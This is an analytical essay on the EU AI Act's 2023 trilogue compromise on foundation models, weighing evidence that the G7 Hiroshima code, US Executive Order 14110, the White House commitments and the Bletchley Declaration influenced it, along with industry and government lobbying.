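# The G7 Hiroshima Code, US Executive Order 14110 and the EU's 2023 Compromise on Foundation Models

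## The AI Act negotiation in 2023 and how influence on it can be shown

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. One of the last questions they settled was how the law should treat foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. While they were still negotiating this, the G7, the White House and the British government issued texts about the same models, and parts of those texts are quite similar to what the EU agreed a few weeks later. Determining whether influence explains the similarity requires knowing how the negotiation ran and having a standard for what counts as evidence.

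### Foundation models and the design of the law

In 2023, members of the European Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data at scale, is designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of distinct tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). GPT-4 is a foundation model, while ChatGPT is a system that runs on such a model and adds an interface. In November 2023 the Commission replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and the final Act kept the new term.

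Foundation models fitted badly into the Commission's 2021 proposal, which attached duties to uses of AI. It banned a few practices, put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses and provided for some transparency elsewhere. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal, the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications to be high-risk. A foundation model has no single use, so nobody can assign it to one of these groups until someone builds something with it. The proposal called for little more from suppliers of pre-trained models than cooperation with the companies that built the finished systems.

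### How a trilogue works

Parliament and the Council must adopt an identical text for an EU law of this kind to pass. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, which are closed meetings between negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU Treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal practice in the 1990s. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

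Each side arrives with a mandate. Staff of the three institutions go through the wording in technical meetings and leave the hard points to the political trilogues, where, as Del Monte puts it, the real negotiation happens. Everyone works from one table, the "four-column document". Its columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and, as the talks go on, the agreed compromise. A real specimen survives in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 10 July from the Council presidency to the national delegations. Green rows mark wording on which the technical teams had provisionally agreed, and yellow rows still awaited a last check by Parliament. (The presidency gave its later notes on the AI Act the same title, so only the dates tell them apart.)

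A deal reached in a trilogue still needs a vote in Parliament and approval by the Council. Members of Parliament may then propose amendments, but any amendment that passes sends the text back into negotiation with the Council. In practice, an outside idea had to reach the negotiators before the deal was made or be added during the technical drafting that followed.

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the 27 governments. Its chief negotiator was Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, were Parliament's co-rapporteurs, the members who lead its team on a law. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was the leading figure for the Commission. The Commission has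 no vote on the final text, but it drafts text, and it did so extensively in November 2023.

To depart from the Council's agreed position, the presidency had to ask the Permanent Representatives Committee, the body of national ambassadors in Brussels, for a revised mandate. It did not yet have one on foundation models in October. In the Council of the EU's note of 17 October 2023, the presidency asked the ambassadors only for "early feedback" on possible compromises and planned to request a mandate before the December meeting.

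### Starting positions and the course of the talks

By summer 2023 the Council of the EU and Parliament had adopted very different positions on general-purpose AI. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose AI systems that might end up in high-risk uses, but only once the Commission had specified how in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. This postponed most of the decision. A provider could also avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after half a year of public excitement about ChatGPT, and wrote duties for all foundation models into the law itself, whatever their eventual use. Providers would have to identify and reduce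 foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts in doing so. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design the model to prevent illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The Council presidency remarked in a note of 28 November 2023 that the Council's position dealt with AI systems and Parliament's with models, which are different parts of the AI supply chain, but that the concerns behind the two positions seemed to be the same.

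The negotiators held their first political trilogue on 14 June, within hours of Parliament's vote, and used the meetings of 18 July and 2–3 October mainly for other parts of the law. They first discussed foundation models in earnest at the fourth trilogue, on 24 October. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) wrote in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that agreement then seemed within reach on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. In a Council of the EU note of 24 November 2023, however, the presidency recorded that the parties had explored possible compromises on foundation models and agreed on none.

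| Date in 2023 | In the EU negotiation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Seven companies make voluntary AI safety promises to the White House |
| 24 October | Fourth political trilogue discusses foundation models | |
| 30 October | | The G7 publishes its voluntary Hiroshima code for AI developers; President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November | | Governments meet at the British AI Safety Summit and issue the Bletchley Declaration |
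| 5–10 November | Spain presents a two-tier draft; France and Germany lead objections; Parliament's team walks out of a technical meeting | |
| 18–19 November | News breaks of a Franco-German-Italian paper for self-regulation; the Commission presents a compromise text | |
| 6–8 December | Fifth political trilogue ends in a provisional agreement | |

Sources differ on two of these dates. Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, but that is a body of national delegates. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that Parliament's negotiators left a technical trilogue on Friday 10 November because the presidency had no clear mandate. The objections probably came on the first day and the walkout on the second. The agreement was reached close to midnight. Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, dated it to 8 December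 and counted 37 hours of negotiation, while the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* gives 9 December.

Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* listed seven technical meetings between 14 November and 4 December, and two more for the week after the final trilogue. A phrase from an outside text could have entered the draft at any of these meetings.

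### What counts as evidence of influence

Trilogues are poorly documented, and the EU's General Court has criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. The available sources are drafts, presidency notes, some press reports and participants' recollections. Four kinds of evidence from these sources can show that an outside text influenced the compromise: explicit citation, shared wording, the order of dates and participants' testimony.

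Suppose the EU is writing a law on delivery drones, and a group of other countries has just published a drone code. Both texts cap noise at 65 decibels.

**An explicit citation** in the recitals of the drone law, stating that the 65-decibel cap follows the drone code, would come close to proving influence because it is tied to one provision. The presidency's note of 17 October contains such a citation, though to another EU law. It proposed a register of "vetted red-testers", outside experts whom a new AI Office would approve to probe models for weaknesses, and stated that the scheme built on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The note also mentions a British proposal for an international AI safety testing framework on which the AI Office could cooperate. This mention proves only that the drafters knew of the proposal, since the note bases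 no duty on it. A recital in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the June text, is even less specific. It calls for a definition of AI in line with the work of international organisations but names no document.

**Shared wording** is evidence of influence only if the wording is distinctive. If both drone texts made operators record "every unplanned contact with a roof, an animal or a washing line", coincidence would be hard to believe, but a shared instruction to fly safely would show nothing. Much of the vocabulary of AI safety in 2023 was similarly general. Anyone in the field might use "risk assessment" or "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The four-column document is of limited help because the "Text Origin" line in many of its rows names only the EU institutions. It would attribute a sentence that the Commission had copied from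 a G7 text, at best, to the Commission.

Dates are better at ruling influence out than at proving it, because a text's publication cannot explain a provision that was already in an earlier EU draft. The presidency's note of 17 October already contained duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable" models, with training computation as a trigger, as well as outside red-teaming and a voluntary code of conduct for providers. The Hiroshima code and Executive Order 14110 came out thirteen days later, so their publication cannot explain why the EU was considering these measures. However, drafts of either text may have circulated earlier, and the White House commitments of July were already public when the presidency wrote the note. The note also left the wording and many of the details open, so an outside text could still have shaped those in November.

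**Participants' testimony.** A negotiator on the drone law might recall in an interview that her team took the cap from the code on the eve of the last session. In a closed negotiation, such testimony is sometimes the only way to learn why a phrase was added, and it is also good evidence of what happened during the talks. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when Parliament's side walked out, he would have put the chance of success at 10 per cent at most. Participants are less reliable about where an idea came from, because they have an interest in the answer. Breton hailed the EU as the first continent with clear rules for AI, and Benifei, quoted by Agence Europe, called the Act the world's first horizontal AI legislation. Politicians who present a law this way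 have little reason to credit a foreign model for part of it, while a supporter of the G7 code would be tempted to give the code credit.

Even when two texts match closely and the dates fit, both may have drawn on a common source. The two sets of drone drafters, for example, may each have copied the 65 decibels from the same acoustics report, published a year earlier. This is a real possibility for the AI Act, because officials in Brussels and Washington were reading the same researchers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of a threshold based on training computation to work by AI governance researchers, including a July 2023 paper that predates both the American order and the presidency's October note.

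The influence may also have run the other way. EU officials might have sat on the committee that wrote the drone code and brought the cap from their own draft. This is quite plausible for the texts of 2023. Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models had been public for five weeks when the companies made their promises to the White House, and for more than four months when the G7 published its code. The EU also takes part in the G7, so any resemblance between the Hiroshima code and the AI Act could come from what the EU itself contributed to the code.

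A resemblance is evidence of influence only if both rival explanations can be ruled out. The strongest evidence is a citation or a credible first-hand account that links a particular provision to a particular outside text, with dates that make the link possible. Distinctive shared wording makes influence probable if the dates fit and no common source is found. Without any of these, a resemblance does not show influence, however close it is.

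Comparing texts also misses one kind of influence. A government might argue that the drone code makes a binding EU noise limit unnecessary. If it won, the code would have kept the limit out of the law, and there would be no shared phrase to find. Evidence of this would be in speeches, letters and non-papers, the unofficial position documents that governments circulate during a negotiation. The Franco-German-Italian paper, which Reuters saw and described in *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), is the obvious place to start.

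## The four initiatives: who wrote them, whom they covered and what force they had

Any argument in late 2023 that these four initiatives made binding EU rules unnecessary depended on what they could require developers to do. Only Executive Order 14110 could compel a company to do anything, and it compelled reporting. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code were voluntary, and the Bletchley Declaration was a statement by governments that no company signed.

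| Initiative (2023) | Authors | Developers or models covered | Consequence of ignoring it | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July | US government and seven companies | Mainly generative models more powerful than any then released | None in the text | Until regulation of the same issues is in force |
| Hiroshima code, 30 October | G7 countries and the EU | "The most advanced AI systems", not defined further | None in the text | While governments develop more lasting rules |
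| Executive Order 14110, 30 October | President Biden's administration | Developers of very large models; owners of very large computing clusters | Possible civil and criminal penalties for not reporting | No end date |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | "Frontier" AI | None in the text | No end date |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight commitments, on subjects such as testing, model security and the labelling of AI-generated images. It names no drafters. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere. At that time, the White House announced that it had "secured" the commitments and that the companies had chosen to make them. Both claims are probably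 true, because officials and companies negotiated the text.

The same announcement listed twenty governments the administration had consulted while developing the commitments. France, Germany and Italy were on the list, so they had known about the American approach for months before their November paper on self-regulation. The White House did not specify what any of them contributed. The EU was not on the list.

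The companies' promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the state of the art. So on the day of the announcement, the companies had not promised to red-team any model they were already selling. Parliament's June position was not limited to models more powerful than those on the market.

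The commitments set no penalty for a company that broke them and created no body to check compliance. The companies did promise to publish reports on their new models, which outsiders could have compared with the companies' conduct. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and announced that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The commitments are therefore an awkward precedent for anyone who wanted voluntary promises instead of a law, because the government that obtained them wanted a law as well.

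The United States still had no sweeping federal rules on AI in September 2026, Axios reported in *EU tech chief* (2026). Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans against catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits, according to the law firm Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). The 2023 commitments do not specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act has already ended them.

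### The Hiroshima code and the EU's part in it

The EU began work on a voluntary code while it was still negotiating its binding law, the AI Act. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, announced that the EU and the United States would write the code together. She was speaking in Sweden after a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides coordinate policy. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) quotes her promise of a draft "within the next weeks". The Independent reported that Vestager expected the AI Act to take up to three years to come into effect and wanted the code to bridge the gap.

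Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told reporters that the code would be open to "all like-minded countries", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The law firm Covington's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that the code was to contain non-binding standards on risk audits and transparency. The EU and US planned to present it to the G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, and companies would then sign up.

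The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on advanced AI, at their summit in Japan on 19 May. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed members' priorities for it over the summer. On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) committed themselves to a code for developers and listed ten principles it might contain. A draft set of principles followed on 13 October, and Covington (2023) reported that the Commission invited comments on it until 20 October. The members agreed on the code while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) on 30 October, with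 eleven principles and the code attached.

The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says that the Commission had "actively worked" with G7 partners to develop the principles and the code since first announcing a code on 31 May. This is good evidence that the transatlantic project became the G7 project, but weaker evidence of who wrote the text, since the Commission had an interest in taking credit and did not identify any provision as its own. Neither the ministers' September statement nor the code mentions the transatlantic plan.

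The wording shows a clear American contribution. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for an insider threat detection program as strong as the protections for a developer's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". That sentence shares twenty consecutive words with the White House commitments, published three months earlier. Several of the ministers' ten principles also closely paraphrase the commitments. Both texts, for example, call for public reports from developers on a model's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This much overlap is not plausibly a coincidence, and the dates suggest that the White House text was the source.

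The EU also seems to have influenced the text. The ministers added "including placing on the market" to principles about what developers should do before and after deployment. The phrase does not appear in the White House text, but it is a standard term in EU product law, and placing a product on the market is one of the events that trigger duties under the AI Act. An EU official probably suggested it, although officials from other countries also know the term. The origin of the eleventh principle, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, is less clear. It was not in the September list, and it matches concerns in Parliament's June position. However, the ministers had already promised in September to keep working on copyright and data protection, and the OECD had found that these were concerns across the G7.

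The finished code came too late to have shaped the Council presidency's note of 17 October, but the ministers' September principles came early enough. They could have encouraged the presidency's idea of a voluntary code of conduct for providers. They did not mention tiers of models or computing power, so those parts of the note must have come from elsewhere.

The G7 code is addressed to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI, whether they are companies, universities, charities or public bodies. Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), a law-firm memo, observed that the code does not conclusively define an advanced AI system. A developer would have had to decide for itself whether it was covered, but the decision had little practical effect because the code carried no sanctions. In their statement of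 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) only called on developers to commit to the code. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* noted that nobody had yet published a list of signatories, and the Commission promised the first names "in the near future".

The code gives G7 members as much freedom as it gives companies. Each jurisdiction can implement the actions in its own way. The ministers had written in September that this could mean laws, voluntary commitments or a combination. The G7 asked developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, and described it as a living document that the G7 would review and update.

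This wording allowed the Commission to promote the code and the AI Act at the same time. In its press release of 30 October, the Commission presented the code as consistent with the binding rules that Parliament and the Council were finalising, and as a complement to them "at international level". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, endorsed the leaders' statement and urged developers to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". The two were compatible because a voluntary code could apply years before the Act and reach countries where the Act never would. But the Commission left open how they would fit together inside the EU, and Cleary Gottlieb warned of legal uncertainty where voluntary and binding rules overlapped.

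The code is still in place and voluntary. The G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider policy framework around it on 1 December 2023, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The EU's final trilogue began five days later. In March 2024 the ministers gave the OECD the task of developing monitoring tools, which became a reporting framework for companies, and in May 2024 Japan launched a group of supporting countries beyond the G7. The Italian, Canadian and French presidencies have since reaffirmed the process, France's in 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

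### Executive Order 14110

The administration announced in September 2023 that it was preparing the order. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, as is normal for executive orders. The exception is Section 4.2, which applies to private companies.

The section of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data), have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples are help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

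It is hard to tell in advance which models meet this definition, so the order used the amount of training computation as an interim test. Officials set the threshold high enough that no model then available would meet it, according to a briefing cited in *The AI Executive Order* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A separate test covered owners of very large computing clusters.

Developers had to give the government three kinds of information, and keep it up to date:

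- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, together with what the company had done to improve safety

Owners of large clusters had to report where these were and how much computing power they had.

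**How the order could bind companies.** A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress provides the power to do so, as Morrison Foerster explained. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, to let the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The act allows the president to demand information and reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence.

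An executive order from 2012 had already delegated this power to the Department of Commerce, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. Order 14110 gave the department 90 days to use it on AI developers, which did not require a vote in Congress. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

The legal argument required a connection between AI models and national defence, which the bureau explained in the preamble to a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024). It said that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models, so the government needs to know how many American companies can build the most capable ones, and whether those models are reliable and secure against attack. The government also has to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models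 to develop weapons. Morrison Foerster expected a debate over whether the Act extended this far. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) also highlighted the use of a 73-year-old security law on the AI industry.

**Reporting without safety standards.** The order made modest demands on developers, though Biden called it the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described section 4.2 as imposing testing and reporting requirements, but only the reporting requirement is clear in the text. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests on certain dangers that they "conducted", so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

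The order also did not set a level of risk that a model must not exceed. If a red team found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report this and describe its countermeasures, but section 4.2 did not require it to fix the problem, wait for an answer or obtain permission before releasing the model. The order directed NIST to write guidelines and best practices with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards. A company that refused to report was in a worse position than one that reported an unsafe model. The White House insisted that the reporting mandate was enforceable, and Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, another law-firm analysis, warned that breaches of the proposed regulation could bring civil and criminal penalties.

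Even if fully implemented, the order would also have given the EU very little information about the models on its own market. Under the proposed regulation, the reporting duties applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States and organisations set up under US law, so a European developer without an American company would not have been covered. Developers would have submitted their reports to the US government in confidence, and European regulators would have had no right to see them.

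### The American rules after the order's revocation

The proposed regulation of 11 September 2024 would have turned the one-off survey into a permanent system. Every quarter, companies above the thresholds would have had to notify the bureau of relevant activities planned for the next six months and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time, and that the work for all new respondents would take 5,000 hours a year.

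The order had no end date, but it depended on the president's support. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. It appears as section 2(ggg) in a list of Biden orders that Trump revoked together, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. The revocation withdrew the instruction that the proposed regulation was meant to carry out. The strongest of the four instruments had lasted less than fifteen months and ended before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

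Trump signed a new executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier outline had provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

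The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. The two orders differ on frontier models. Biden's required developers to send the government information but gave officials no access to a model before its release. Under Trump's order, officials can get that access if developers agree to it, though developers may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September 2026 that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." The White House does not plan to publish the framework, Axios reported, so outsiders cannot check what a review involves.

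### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government convened and chaired the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration is formally the joint work of the 28 countries and the EU, which agreed to it on the first day. The 28 included China and six EU member states: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, which then held the Council presidency. The declaration is the only one of the four texts that China supported.

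The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concerns "frontier" AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models, that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. It also covers narrow systems with similarly dangerous capabilities. The Commission's switch to "general-purpose AI model" later that month is not evidence of the declaration's influence, since the Council had used a similar term since 2022.

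The declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, for example through testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities. It has no list of required measures, no supervisor and no sanctions. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", while accepting that these might differ between countries. They also acknowledged the value of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and of cooperation on codes of conduct. Supporters of the AI Act and of self-regulation could both quote parts of the declaration.

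Companies took part in a separate statement on safety testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of governments and ten AI companies recognised the importance of working together. The group included the EU, France, Germany, Italy and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, but not China. This too was only a chair's statement of what a session had concluded.

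The signatories set no end date for the declaration and agreed to meet again in 2024. New Zealand joined that October. The summit's practical results were a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the British AI Safety Institute. The UK Parliament heard that the institute would test models and do safety research. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and their agenda widened beyond safety to include economic opportunity. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, and the United States declined to sign the final statement in Paris.

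## How supporters and opponents of binding rules used the initiatives in the negotiation

Companies were citing international practice against the EU's draft before the G7 published its code. In mid-October 2023, while the Spanish presidency was developing its tiered approach, Google sent EU governments a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google called the tiers "out of step with international co-regulatory approaches", in which companies and public authorities work out rules together. It asked for an AI Act that was compatible with international efforts and did not duplicate them. Seven weeks later, on the eve of the final trilogue, supporters of binding rules were citing Executive Order 14110 to support their case.

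### Industry's appeal to international practice

Google did not name the approaches it had in mind, but it probably meant the White House commitments, which it had signed in July, and perhaps the ten principles that the G7's digital ministers had listed in September. It wanted to replace the tiers with binding rules that covered general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. It also proposed that the Commission work with industry and AI experts to draw up a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

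Google was willing to accept an extra tier for very capable models if membership depended on tests of their performance rather than, for example, training computation. But it wanted the choice of tests, the models in scope and the ways developers should reduce the risks to be decided in voluntary codes "or similar fora". The companies would therefore have helped decide whether the rules applied to them. Google argued that research was moving too fast for legislation, and that any method for measuring capabilities that lawmakers had already fixed would by now be obsolete.

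Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained many of the companies' papers through freedom of information requests. Its *Byte by byte* presented Google's demand as a rejection of the whole tier for advanced models. This slightly overstates the demand, because the tier Google asked negotiators to reject outright was a separate one for widely used general-purpose systems.

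Google weakened its appeal to international practice by also writing that consensus standards and best practices for these models did not yet exist. The tiers could hardly have conflicted with standards and practices that did not exist. Google may have been thinking only of procedure, since the White House had negotiated its commitments with the companies, while the EU was about to impose duties on them. The procedures did differ in this way, although the White House also wanted binding rules.

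On external testing, the G7 code that appeared two weeks later was closer to the presidency's position than to Google's. Google had argued that a general duty to let outsiders red-team models would be disproportionate, because there were too few qualified testers and the same people might learn the secrets of several competitors. The code is voluntary, but it calls for "independent external testing measures" in addition to developers' own tests.

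Microsoft, by contrast, asked EU governments in a paper dated 13 October to regulate foundation models but to focus "only on the most capable category". The press did not report the tiered approach until 17 October, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from the dates that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Both companies resisted compulsory checks by outsiders, and Microsoft wanted to delete Parliament's references to independent experts.

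In late November, the trade associations joined in. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement that many national industry associations signed, welcomed some governments' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. The associations' main argument was cost. They wrote that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75 per cent for 2030, and that a firm with 50 employees might have to spend well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act.

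That figure applies to companies that build products with AI. Lighter rules for model developers would not obviously reduce it and might even increase it. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's safety tests, so it depends on what the developer tells it. The researcher Jascha Bareis made this objection in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), arguing that self-regulation for foundation models would shift compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of businesses and public agencies that used their models.

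DigitalEurope did not cite the G7 code, which was by then more than three weeks old. Four days later, six other associations, including the software lobby BSA, came closer to doing so. In their *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), they wrote that any duties for foundation models should take account of "ongoing multinational and multi-stakeholder fora" and leave room for co-regulation. This wording was close to Google's from October and just as vague. The associations did not explain which duty in the draft conflicted with which international text.

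### The American government's criticism of the draft

The US government had made a more detailed case against Parliament's text. According to Bloomberg's *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*, first published on 6 October 2023, the State Department had sent European officials an analysis with line-by-line edits to some provisions. The department warned that the law would favour companies that could afford to comply and hurt smaller ones, and that jobs and investment might move elsewhere. It called some of the terms in Parliament's rules "vague or undefined" and objected that Parliament was regulating how developers made AI models, when the risk lay in how people used them.

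This may be the American non-paper from August 2023 that, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Politico had already reported on. That non-paper also suggested edits, including one that would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

Bloomberg's report also links this criticism to the origins of the Hiroshima code. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, objected to several of Parliament's proposals on generative AI when he met Commission officials in Sweden at the end of May. On the same visit, he and Margrethe Vestager announced a joint voluntary code. Washington was promoting a voluntary text while opposing parts of a binding one. But Bloomberg found that the Americans were sending "mixed messages", and some American officials had started to look more favourably on mandatory rules, so the episode does not establish that they wanted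 the code to replace the law.

The State Department's preference for regulating uses of AI rather than models became harder to defend on 30 October, when Biden signed an order requiring developers to report to the government because of the kind of model they were training, before anyone had used it. The American government could no longer object in principle to duties that applied to models, though the department could still have complained about the cost of Parliament's rules, which required developers to reduce risks as well as report on them.

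Three weeks before the G7 published its code, one of Bloomberg's sources said that some EU governments had raised the same concerns as the State Department.

### The Franco-German-Italian non-paper

On the day the code and the order came out, the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met industry representatives in Rome. Their joint communiqué, reproduced by the Italian Embassy in Paris in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is about innovation, investment and red tape. Robert Habeck, the German minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe and that the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application". The ministers did not mention the Hiroshima code, although their heads of government had just adopted it. Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister, promised to take the subject to the G7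 in 2024, when Italy would chair it.

Italy, France and Germany circulated their non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), nineteen days later, on 18 November. It shares thirteen consecutive words with the Rome communiqué, including the capital C, in a passage on "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies". The passage almost certainly came from the communiqué or from notes used for both documents. The non-paper's reference to the G7 did not appear in the communiqué.

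The governments accepted binding rules for AI applications, including general-purpose AI systems. They opposed "un-tested norms" for the foundation models underlying them and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They also rejected a two-tier approach, without giving a reason.

The mandatory part was a model card for every foundation model, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples of its contents from current industry practice, including the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

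The non-paper proposed no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, but it would first need an analysis and an impact assessment. The non-paper did not specify how long the observation period would be. The Commission usually carries out an impact assessment before it proposes a law, so sanctions might have required new legislation and taken years.

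Suppose a developer published a model card that omitted a serious weakness its own testers had found. Under this proposal, a competitor or customer who discovered the omission could have reported it, and the authority could have made the case public but could not have fined the developer. If the developer had described the weakness accurately in the card, it would have met the mandatory requirement without having to fix the weakness.

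The governments mentioned the G7 in only one sentence, which said the codes of conduct "could follow principles defined at the G7 level through the Hiroshima process". The same sentence refers to Article 69 of the draft Act, which already encouraged voluntary codes for AI outside the high-risk category. This citation shows that the governments used the G7's work as an argument in the negotiation, but only loosely, since they did not name any of the eleven principles or explain how a code would apply them. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* made the connection sound firmer, reporting that the three governments wanted self-regulation "in line with" the G7 principles.

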